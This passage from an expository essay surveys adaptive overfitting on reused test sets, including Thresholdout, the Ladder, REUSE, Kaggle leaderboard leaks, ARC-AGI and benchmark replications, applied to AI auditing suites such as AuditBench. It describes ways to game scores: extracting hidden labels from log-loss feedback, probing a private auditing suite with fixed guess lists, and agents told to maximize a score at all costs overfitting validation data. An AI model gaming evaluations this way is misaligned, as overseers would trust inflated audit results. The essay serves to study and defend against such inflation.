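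Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 development cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations on the development set, and combined them into a classifier. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases, but this one scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes. Cross-validation would also have overstated the accuracy, since it would use the same data to choose the attributes and test the classifier.

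With Thresholdout in place, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, as expected from a threshold of 4 points. In another run, 20 of the attributes carried some information and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection didn't come from blocking all progress.

The experiment used less noise than the theorem requires, and the researchers say the theorem's constants are not meant for direct use. The formal guarantee would require about 1.3 million held-out cases to answer 50 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, on a budget of one overfitted question.

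### The Ladder

A leaderboard has an easier job than Thresholdout, because it only needs to be right about the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt take advantage of this with the Ladder, which works as follows for a step size η:

1. Score each new submission in private.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than η, publish its score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

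A contestant who makes a small improvement, or none, learns nothing beyond that fact. The proof counts possible histories, as in the example of the 50 versions. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the published best can improve by η at most about 1/η times. A complete history is therefore just a short list of when the best score changed and what it changed to. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of k exact scores, so the union bound over them gives a much smaller margin. A larger step allows fewer histories but makes the published score coarser. With the best compromise, the error after k submissions is at most of order

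( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The number of submissions again affects the error only through its logarithm. The tradeoff is that the error now falls with the cube root of n, the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of the four times as many needed for a fixed set of tools.

The boosting attack gains little against the Ladder because, on average, only six or seven of 400 random lists set a new record, and the attacker learns nothing useful about the others. In the simulation with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists. That simulation used a variant without a fixed step size, which publishes a score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. This standard error is small when two tools succeed on mostly the same cases, so the variant can detect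 fairly small real gains. On 1,785 real contest submissions, the variant produced nearly the same ranking as full disclosure.

### What no remedy can do

Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log(k)/n) for k submissions scored on n test examples, even if all the submissions are fixed in advance. A better algorithm can remove the extra error that comes from adapting submissions to earlier scores, but not the ordinary sampling error of a small test.

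There is also a computational limit on answering every question accurately, rather than just tracking the best score so far. Adding random noise to each answer lets n cases support roughly n² adaptive questions. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and then Thomas Steinke and Ullman, showed that it is hard to do better. Dwork and colleagues summarize the result as saying that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that answers more than about n² such questions needs a running time exponential in the dimension of the data. The proof assumes an opponent who knows the true population and is trying to cause an error, which is very different from a researcher trying to improve a tool.

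*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack on the Ladder for cases where the contestant already knows some of the answers. The contestant gets a few of these wrong on purpose at first, then corrects them one at a time, so that each new random list can set a record and receive a new score. In a testbed suite, the models whose behavior every tool finds could serve as the known answers. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds noise to both the comparison and the published score, which lowers the guaranteed error to about n^(−0.4). In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized the attack.

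Small test sets are even more vulnerable. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) organize biomedical contests, which may have data from only a few dozen patients. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, they simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each, all unrelated to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases to compute the leaderboard scores. The simulated attacker submitted a prediction based on each measurement alone and noted which one last changed the Ladder's published score. The attacker then submitted that measurement paired with each of the others, again noted the last one to change the score, and continued in the same way. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, while the true error was close to 1, which is no better than guessing the average.

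The proposed fix replaces the published score with an average over random resamplings of the test cases, making it harder to see which measurement helped. It did better than the plain Ladder in experiments. Limiting the number of submissions would also have stopped this attack, though it would slow honest contestants too. The leaderboard had about 40 cases, roughly the size of a testbed suite for auditing tools.

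Finally, the Ladder relies on a shared definition of "best". *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers a benchmark with several criteria that users can weight as they like. A submission that sets no record overall may still set one under some weighting, so more submissions earn feedback. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases needed still grows like log k. But if the number of criteria grows only in proportion to log k, the number of test cases needed rises to order √k, the same as without the Ladder.

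A version of the boosting attack produced this problem on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending each prompt to one of two models, much like the rules for choosing between tools A and B. One leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. Another showed a submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The attacker's final rule never came first on held-out cases, but it came first on the reused cases in 49% of trials with the overall score and 95% with task-by-task results. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and the paper does not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. AuditBench also breaks down its results by behavior and by recipe, which gives developers many ways to come first.

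### Applying the remedies to a few dozen models

All of this work is aimed at large test sets. The next table gives the guarantees for smaller ones after 50 submissions, with 95% confidence. The "one-bit Ladder" entry uses a variant from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). In this variant, the developer learns only whether each submission beat the best so far and must stop after seven improvements.

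| Guaranteed margin, in points | n = 10,000 | n = 56 | n = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tools fixed in advance | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| One-bit Ladder, at the seventh improvement | 3 | 44 | 89 |
| 50 yes-or-no answers of any kind | 4 | 59 | over 100 |
| Ladder with rounded scores | 15 | 88 | over 100 |

The margins for 56 or 14 cases are all too wide to confirm a gain of 10 points. Sharper inequalities could narrow them somewhat, by up to about half where scores are far from 50%, but they would still be wide. Adding noise wouldn't help either, because the level that protected Hardt's leaderboard, 3/√n, is 3 points for 10,000 cases but 40 points for 56, which would hide any difference between two auditing tools.

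The one-bit Ladder is still the most promising of these for a small suite, because it gives up little of practical value. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models on eight machine-learning datasets, and agents that saw only "improved" or "not improved" did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a similar method for science in general. A researcher may explore one part of the data freely, but tests on the held-out part return only pass or fail, and the researcher stops once a few hypotheses have passed. The number of false hypotheses that a held-out set of n cases can reject is then exponential in n, compared with about n² for the reusable holdout.

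A small test suite can support very few accepted improvements if developers want a guarantee for each one. REUSE, a method from Sun and colleagues, offers such a guarantee. It compares each candidate with the current version case by case, counts the cases where only one of them succeeds, and accepts the candidate only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance could explain. The developer learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted. The evidence required for acceptance increases with every round and every acceptance, to cover all the histories that could have occurred. In 30 trial runs on a classification task with 2,000 test cases, 20.7% of the changes that a common search method accepted were useless or harmful. REUSE accepted no such changes and ended with about the same real improvement as the best of its rivals.

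Suppose REUSE is applied to an auditing suite with 12 candidate tools per round and an overall error rate of 5%, half of it reserved for estimating the size of the gain, and each model is counted as solved or not. To be accepted in the first round, a candidate must win on at least 11 models and lose on none. On 14 independent cases, a starting tool that already solves 5 leaves only 9 to win, so no candidate could pass. On 56 independent cases with 20 already solved, 36 are left to win. That allows at most two acceptances, because the second needs 18 further wins without a loss and the third needs 24. A developer who chooses among candidates on other models and submits only one needs just 8 wins in the first round, which is a strong reason to do nearly all the development on other models.

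These methods also require that developers learn nothing about the test cases beyond the official answers. AuditBench can't meet that condition, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the agent and the evaluation framework so that others could improve tools on them. Anyone can read the transcripts of a failed audit, which reveal far more than a score does, and change the tool accordingly. To use the Ladder or REUSE, someone would have to train further models, keep them private and run other people's tools on them.

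A group that can train private models has the simpler option of using them only once. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach for self-modifying agents. It freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample, so the ordinary union bound applies without counting histories. For one frozen tool and 56 new independent models, the worst-case margin is 18 points, which is still wide but holds no matter how many times the developers tuned the tool on the old suite.

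## What Kaggle competitions show

The guarantees for a reused test cover the worst case, and results in ordinary practice may be much better. The largest record of ordinary practice comes from Kaggle, a website founded in 2010 that hosts machine-learning contests. A company or research group supplies the data and a scoring rule, and anyone can enter.

Contestants get a training set with the correct answers (labels) and a test set without them. Kaggle secretly divides the test set into two parts, and contestants submit predictions for all of it, often many times over several months. After each submission, the public leaderboard shows the score on one part. The private leaderboard, which decides the prizes, uses the scores on the other part and stays hidden until the deadline.

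The public score corresponds to S, the score on cases that guided development. The private score estimates R, because the private cases normally come from the same source but gave contestants no feedback. Every contest therefore measures S − R for every submission. It doesn't measure R − P, the error from distribution shift, because the public and private cases share whatever peculiarities the data has.

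### How information about the hidden cases escapes

Returned scores can mislead contestants who aren't trying to extract the answers. In Kaggle's 2014 Higgs boson contest, close to 2,000 participants tried to pick out the simulated particle collisions that had produced a Higgs boson. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team's score, plotted against the share of background collisions it let through, has a sharp peak for the public cases that is missing for the private ones.

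A score can also be precise enough to reveal individual labels. Many contests use log-loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the contestant gave to the correct labels. Suppose a case belongs to one of three categories and a contestant gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss on that case will be 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30, so the loss identifies the category.

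Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, extended this to several cases at a time and tried it on a contest about cervical cancer screening, run by Intel and MobileODT. Its first stage had 512 test images in three categories, and Kaggle returned the log-loss on all of them up to five times a day. For most submissions, Whitehill did the following:

1. Choose six images with unknown labels, and give them uneven probabilities such that each of the 729 possible labelings would produce a clearly different loss.
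2. Give every other unknown image a probability of one third for each category, so that its loss is the same whatever its label.
3. Submit, subtract the known losses from the returned score, and find the labeling of the six images that matches what is left.
4. Fill in those six labels and repeat with the next six.

Whitehill never trained a classifier, but after 98 submissions he had all 512 labels and a perfect score, which put him fourth out of 848 teams. The final ranking used a test set about four times as large, and he fell to 225th. He still finished ahead of more than 600 teams because that set included the 512 images whose labels he had. He recommends ranking contestants only on cases they have never received a score for.

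Another common score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example in which a contestant assigns 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 to four cases. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third cases must be positive and the others negative, since no other labeling gives that score. Deducing every label this way soon becomes impractical for larger tests, because the number of labelings that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the number of cases. A contestant with a high AUC can still deduce some of the labels. With 45 negative and 55 positive cases and an AUC of 0.985, the seven lowest-ranked cases must be negative and the 17 highest-ranked must be positive.

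A private auditing suite could leak in a similar way. Suppose it has 14 behaviors, each in the same number of models, and allows ten guesses per model, as AuditBench does. Someone could submit an agent that makes the same ten guesses for every model. A score of 3/14 would show that three of the ten behaviors are in the suite, and a few more submissions with different lists would show which three. The organizers could prevent this by rejecting agents whose guesses don't depend on the model.

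Contestants sometimes find clues in the data itself. The 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge asked them to predict links between anonymous members of a real online network. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes how the winning team identified many members in the test set from a partial crawl of the network. The team used ordinary machine learning for the rest of the test set and beat 118 other teams.

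A 2015 contest called Flavours of Physics is an even closer parallel to auditing suites. The task was to detect a particle decay that nobody has observed, so the organizers simulated the positive cases, while much of the background came from real measurements. A classifier could therefore score well by telling simulated data from real data. The organizers expected this and required every entry to pass two checks, one of which tested whether the classifier treated simulated and real examples of a well-understood decay alike. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that the top teams got around the checks and reached a perfect score of 1.0 with solutions that were useless for physics.

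Vicens Gaitan shared a separate prize, judged by physicists. He had added simulated examples of the well-understood decay to the training data and labeled them as background, so recognizing a simulation no longer helped the classifier. Model organisms pose the same problem as the simulated decays, because an auditing tool can score well by detecting fine-tuning.

The last source of trouble is a test set that isn't split at random, because contestants may be able to tell which cases count toward the public score and tune their predictions for those cases separately. In the first track of the 2012 KDD Cup, for example, the organizers split the test set by time, so the timestamps showed which part each case belonged to.

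A split by time can also reward a pattern that is about to end. In the M5 Forecasting contest, teams forecast Walmart's sales over 28 days, with a public period followed by a private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by about 1.02 to 1.05, which suited the public period and the usual June rise in sales, but sales didn't rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 dropped a long way, and some that had avoided the multipliers climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. This loss combines overfitting with distribution shift, and the two leaderboards alone can't separate them.

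### A survey of 120 contests

These cases were picked because something went wrong. To find out how common such problems are, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Of these contests, 34 were scored by accuracy, the share of correct predictions, and the rest by AUC, log-loss or similar measures.

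The researchers examined the accuracy contests at three levels, each more sensitive than the one before.

The first test was to plot every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If contestants had been overfitting heavily, public scores would have kept rising while private scores leveled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the line of best fit stayed close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

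They then looked at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, which had probably adapted most to the public cases. The next table shows the four accuracy contests with the most submissions.

| Contest | Submissions | Public cases | Private cases | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 696 | 696 | Public and private scores agree |
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public scores about 1 point too high |
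| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Public scores about 1 point too low |
| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Public and private scores agree |

(The sizes come from the paper's appendix. For the voting contest, the main text instead gives about 249,000 cases in each part.)

Only the Allstate contest shows the pattern that overfitting would produce, and the effect is about 1 point. The worst-case formula for yes-or-no answers gives a margin of 38 points for 24,532 answers about 59,657 cases, and Kaggle's contestants saw full scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Ordinary contestants evidently overfit far less than the worst case allows.

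The third level asks whether a gap between public and private accuracy is larger than chance would produce. It uses a null model, a description of what would happen if there were no overfitting at all. Take a submission that makes a certain number of mistakes on the whole test set, and deal the cases at random into a public and a private part of the contest's actual sizes. The mistakes will rarely divide in exact proportion. If ε is the gap that the researchers observed, the p-value is the probability that a random deal would produce one at least as large:

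p = Pr( |public accuracy − private accuracy| ≥ ε )

Suppose a submission is wrong on 20% of the cases, the two parts are equal in size, and its error rates on them differ by 1 percentage point. With 200 cases in total, a random split produces a gap at least that large about 86% of the time. With 20,000 cases the figure is about 8%, and with 200,000 it is less than one in ten million. So with enough cases, a gap too small to matter can have a tiny p-value.

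If chance were the only cause, the p-values in a contest would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05. Among the four largest contests, this was roughly true of all submissions only in the voting contest. It was also roughly true of each team's first submission in the speech and Cdiscount contests. The other groups of submissions had more small p-values than chance would produce. P-values were smallest for the top 10% of submissions, larger for all submissions and largest for first submissions. Adaptation to the public cases would produce this order.

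This is probably a sign of mild overfitting, but the null model is too simple to confirm it. The model assumes a new random split of the cases for each submission, whereas a real contest uses one split for everybody. Many contestants use the same software and make the same mistakes, so an unlucky split can give thousands of submissions a small p-value at once.

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions in each accuracy contest. Most of these averages fell between −2 and +2 points, spread about evenly around zero, and five contests had larger positive gaps. Contests with other scoring rules had similar gaps, though the researchers couldn't compute p-values for them from Kaggle's data. They conclude that there was little to no sign of adaptive overfitting, and that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem.

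Later contests may have had larger gaps. Bönisch and Losaria, whose data run to 2025, put the average difference between public and private scores at 5–10% of the range of public scores. That figure isn't comparable with 1 point of accuracy. It counts differences in both directions, so noise alone raises it, and a single very bad score can lower the figure by widening the range. It also includes contests such as Optiver's, where the private scores came from stock prices recorded after submissions closed.

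### Why rank changes are a poor sign of overfitting

Kaggle's users pay more attention to the "shake-up", the change in ranks when the private leaderboard appears. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to use it because ranks can change greatly even when scores barely change. Suppose 500 teams have accuracies spread evenly between 80% and 81% on a test of 10,000 cases. The standard error of each score is 0.4 percentage points, and a shift of that size can move a team past 200 others.

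The fall from first to eighth place in the Higgs contest would therefore be weak evidence by itself, especially since Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe the top ten as tightly packed. The peak that appeared only in the public data and the team's own account of its method are much stronger evidence.

### The contests with large gaps

Roelofs and colleagues looked through Kaggle's forums and data descriptions for the causes of the five large gaps.

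| Contest | Public cases | Private cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Split not random |
| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 | 2,313 | Seven people, split not random |
| PadhAI text detection | 90 | 210 | Small test set |
| KaKR 2019 | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Review sentiment (light version) | 400 | 100 | Small test set |

The TAU contest had the largest gap. Contestants had to identify a floor surface from a robot's movements. The organizers hadn't meant the robot's orientation to be informative, but the floor sloped in some places, so orientation could reveal where the robot was. To limit this, they cut the recordings into short pieces and assigned separate pieces to the public and private parts. The two parts still differed in kind, so the gap can't be read as a measure of overfitting.

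The PadhAI contest had 90 public cases, fewer than any other contest in the table. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would typically score about 5 points differently on the 90 public and 210 private cases by chance alone. Everyone was also scored on the same 90 public cases, so if these happened to be easy, every public score would be too high, even for contestants who submitted only once. A small test set also makes it easier to work out which cases are public and then overfit to them.

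The 4,058 test cases in DecMeg2014, the brain-recording contest, came from only seven people, and the organizers split the test set into public and private parts by person instead of mixing all the recordings. Brain signals vary from person to person, so a method could suit the people in the public part and do worse on the others. For a question about people in general, the effective number of cases is closer to seven than to 4,058. Similarly, repeated runs on AuditBench add data about the same 14 behaviors but reveal little about how a tool would perform on other behaviors.

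Roelofs and colleagues don't count the five contests as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Excluding them is reasonable in a survey of ordinary machine learning, where most test sets are large, but it removes the contests that most resemble a suite of auditing testbeds. However, a small test set doesn't always produce a large gap. Another review-sentiment contest had 50 public and 50 private cases and 1,770 submissions, and a contest based on CIFAR-10 images had only 300 public cases, but neither was among the five.

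### How far the result carries over to auditing

Roelofs and colleagues suggest, based on the accuracy contests, that a test set should have at least 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, though a reliable recommendation would need broader study. Their plot counts public and private cases together. AuditBench's 56 models are about 1/180 of that minimum, and its 14 behaviors are about 1/700. Training more models is unlikely to close that gap, so Kaggle's good record is no reassurance about auditing suites.

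Kaggle's contestants also have two protections that developers of auditing tools mostly lack. The first is a labeled training set, which lets them test ideas without using the leaderboard. Gábor Melis, who won the Higgs contest, attributed his edge to careful cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest. Developers who use AuditBench have to develop and test on the same models unless they set some aside. The second protection is the private leaderboard, which decides the prize, so contestants know that a score fitted to the public cases won't win. AuditBench has no second ranking to check the scores that developers publish.

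MS MARCO, a benchmark for search engines, ranks systems on 5,793 public queries and limits each group to two submissions a month. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, also had every system in its document ranking answer 45 further queries that didn't count toward the ranking. When the researchers repeatedly resampled these 45 queries, the leading system came fourth on average. They argue that a system that led only through overfitting would not have stayed in the top five of about 40. The leading system's rank also varied much more on the 45 queries than on the public ones. A hidden set about the size of an auditing suite can therefore expose a system that succeeds only on the public cases, but it would probably miss a score inflated by a few points.

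Craswell and colleagues also raise the risk that the field as a whole can overfit, even when each group submits only once or twice, because groups share code and learn from each other which methods score well. Limits on submissions do less to prevent this. The leading system came from an institution with two submissions, while the most active institution had 12. Auditing research faces the same risk because everyone chooses tools using the same few suites.

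### One hundred puzzles, ten thousand scores

The ARC-AGI benchmark is closer in size to auditing suites. It consists of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems, and its organizers run contests on private puzzles. In their report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), they acknowledge that all four contests up to then had used the same 100 private tasks for the leaderboard, and that participants had received on the order of 10,000 scores. Each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks, so the organizers saw a significant risk of overfitting. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces the successor benchmark, adds that leaderboard gains might reflect adaptation to those 100 tasks instead of better reasoning.

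Both papers describe a risk, but neither measures how much scores were inflated. The puzzles are hard to attack by Whitehill's method, because a wrong answer scores zero and reveals little about the right one. Participants could more easily learn which kinds of program happened to work on these tasks. A team could have gained a lot this way in 2020, when the best single submission solved 20% of the private tasks but all the teams together solved 49%. The organizers take the second figure as a sign that too many of the tasks can be solved by brute-force search.

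Comparing public and private results doesn't settle the question either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that scores drop by 10–20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the public tasks also seem to have been easier from the start, so some drop would be expected without any tuning. In the survey, systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, against 38.8% for systems tested on more. The survey attributes this difference to chance, selective choice of tasks and the difficulty of noticing overfitting on a small test.

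The organizers responded by giving the new benchmark 120 semi-private tasks for the leaderboard during a contest and a separate 120 for the final ranking, instead of using one set for both (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The semi-private tasks could still leak, because testing commercial models means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. An auditing suite would also risk leakage if an investigator agent ran on a company's servers, since the transcripts would describe the hidden models.

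### When software makes the attempts

Software can keep resubmitting long after a person would get tired and stop. Researchers have long used automated search to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and AI agents now write, test and revise the code themselves.

In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn separated the luck of the winner from adaptive overfitting by comparing two kinds of search. Random search tries settings without regard to earlier scores, so only the choice of the best one can inflate its result. Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to predict which settings will do well, and tries those next. They ran both on 64 datasets, with 250 attempts per search and 100 repetitions. They scored each attempt on a validation set, which guided the search, and on a test set that the search never used.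 The validation set had at most 500 cases in the main experiment.

The settings finally chosen by Bayesian optimization averaged 3.3 accuracy points higher on the validation set than on the test set for datasets with two classes, and 2.9 points higher for datasets with more. To isolate the adaptive part, the researchers averaged the gap over all the settings the search proposed at each step, regardless of which won. That average should stay near zero unless the search is fitting peculiarities of the validation set. It rose significantly during the search on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets and 16 of the 19 with more classes, but on only three of 16 datasets where the task was to predict a number.

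On one census dataset that the paper follows in detail, proposals in the last steps had an average gap of about 0.8 points and the winning settings had a gap of 2.2, so most of the inflation came from picking a lucky winner. With 100 validation cases, the winner from Bayesian optimization was only 1.1 times as inflated as the winner from random search. With 5,000 cases it was 3.3 times as inflated, because luck now added little to the random search winner's score. Bayesian optimization still found better settings than random search, so its real gains outweighed the overfitting. If auditing suites behave similarly, trying many variants of a tool on 56 models and keeping the best causes most of the inflation, whether or not earlier scores guided the variants.

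AI agents have a reputation for overfitting more than human competitors do. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle contests and records how often they would have won a medal. In 2025 Toledo and colleagues found that agents would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their runs if they had chosen their final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. Some of this gap would appear even without overfitting, because choosing by test score also selects submissions that were lucky on the test.

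Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected that unreliable scoring was to blame. In earlier systems, agents reported their own scores, which bugs sometimes inflated. Candidates could also be tested on different random splits of the data, so a mediocre program could survive because its split was easy. *AIRA2* fixed the splits in advance, with 80% of the labeled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the labels for either 10% portion.

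Under these rules, the agents' average position on the Kaggle leaderboards kept rising with longer searches, from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring, rather than agents memorizing the validation data, had caused the "overfitting" in earlier work. The equivalent precaution in auditing is to compare all versions of a tool on the same models, with the same agent, judge and number of runs, and to choose the final version by its results on models that the search never used.

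Bertran and colleagues, whose agents did as well with one-bit feedback as with exact scores, propose that ordinary searches overfit so little because successful strategies are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size, can't hold much information about particular test cases. To test this, they had one agent develop a model using validation scores and another compress its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent, given the prompt and the training data but not the validation set, largely matched the original performance.

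A short description gives a much stronger guarantee against overfitting on a large test than on a small one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the simplest bound for a 32-token prompt gives a margin of 14 points on 10,000 cases and no guarantee on 56. Bertran and colleagues point out that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

The same agents behaved very differently when they could read the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where an agent set a new record, its validation result was more than 10% better than its held-out result. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. AuditBench is public, so an agent told to raise a tool's score on it would have the same kind of access.

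## What happened when benchmarks were rebuilt

Most benchmarks have no hidden test data like that behind Kaggle's private leaderboard, so to find out whether years of reuse have inflated the scores, researchers have to build a second test set by the original procedure and run the old systems on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for the two best-known image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000). Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade and commonly tuned their models' settings directly on the test images.

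### New pictures from the old sources

CIFAR-10's pictures came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, and paid students labeled them. Recht and colleagues built a new set of 2,000 pictures from the same collection, matching the mix of search keywords within each category. Two graduate students on their team labeled the pictures under the original instructions.

For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They then showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that showed a given object, as ImageNet's creators had done. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in the old set and choose 10,000 new pictures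 to match.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equals about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
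| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is S − R, the inflation that comes from tuning on the old pictures. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures differ in kind from the old ones despite the efforts to match them. The rest is chance, which for 10,000 pictures is about 1 point either way, too small to explain the drops.

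### Why the slope matters

It takes a comparison of many models to tell how much of a drop comes from tuning and how much from a difference in the pictures, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the test. As in the survey of Kaggle contests, heavy overfitting would have made scores on the new set level off as scores on the old set rose, so a line fitted to the new scores against the old ones would have had a slope well below 1.

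The slopes were above 1. On CIFAR-10 the line was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

so two models with old accuracies of 90% and 95% would score about 79% and 88% on the new pictures, and a lead of 5 points would grow to more than 8. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11.

A steep slope doesn't mean that newer models cope better with unfamiliar pictures, though. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every classifier has a skill s and every picture a difficulty, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

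Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal bell curve. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier moves the same distance along the curve. That distance costs few points near 100%, where the curve is flat, and many points in the middle, so the slope comes out above 1 without any change in how robust the models are.

The published accuracies fit this account well. When the drops are converted to distances along the curve, the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table all fall by between 0.42 and 0.47, and better models do not tend to fall further. The eight ImageNet models fall by between 0.31 and 0.36, with the best models falling slightly further than the rest. That difference amounts to less than 2 points of accuracy for the top model, so overfitting could have grown over time, but only a little.

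This comparison can't detect overfitting that affects all models equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same source as the old one.

### Where the drop came from

The main suspected cause is the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues used the same Flickr candidates to make two more ImageNet test sets with higher selection frequencies.

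| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labeled pictures of the right objects, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them.

The remaining drop was still puzzling, because the matched set should have been as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor examples of their category, so a candidate that seven or eight of ten workers select is often a worse picture that scored high by chance. ImageNet's creators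 had already filtered out the poor examples, so an original picture with the same score is more likely to be as good as its score suggests. Matching the scores therefore produced a set that was harder than the original. In a simplified example from the paper, matching with ten workers per picture produces a set in which 29% of the pictures are in effect unfiltered candidates.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers look at each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although Recht and colleagues had measured the new ones as slightly higher. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Any overfitting common to all models would probably account for no more than that remainder. Matching a new auditing suite to an old one by difficulty risks the same bias if a few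 noisy audits are the only measure of difficulty.

### The lost digits

MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the early 1990s, now has a second test set from almost exactly the same source as the first. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost and played no part in 25 years of published results. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original government archive. The only description of the original procedure was two paragraphs long, so they adjusted their image processing until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel.

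Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits than on the old ones for every kind of classifier. An early neural network's error rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model's rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The classifiers ranked in almost exactly the same order on both sets, and the same model came first on each.

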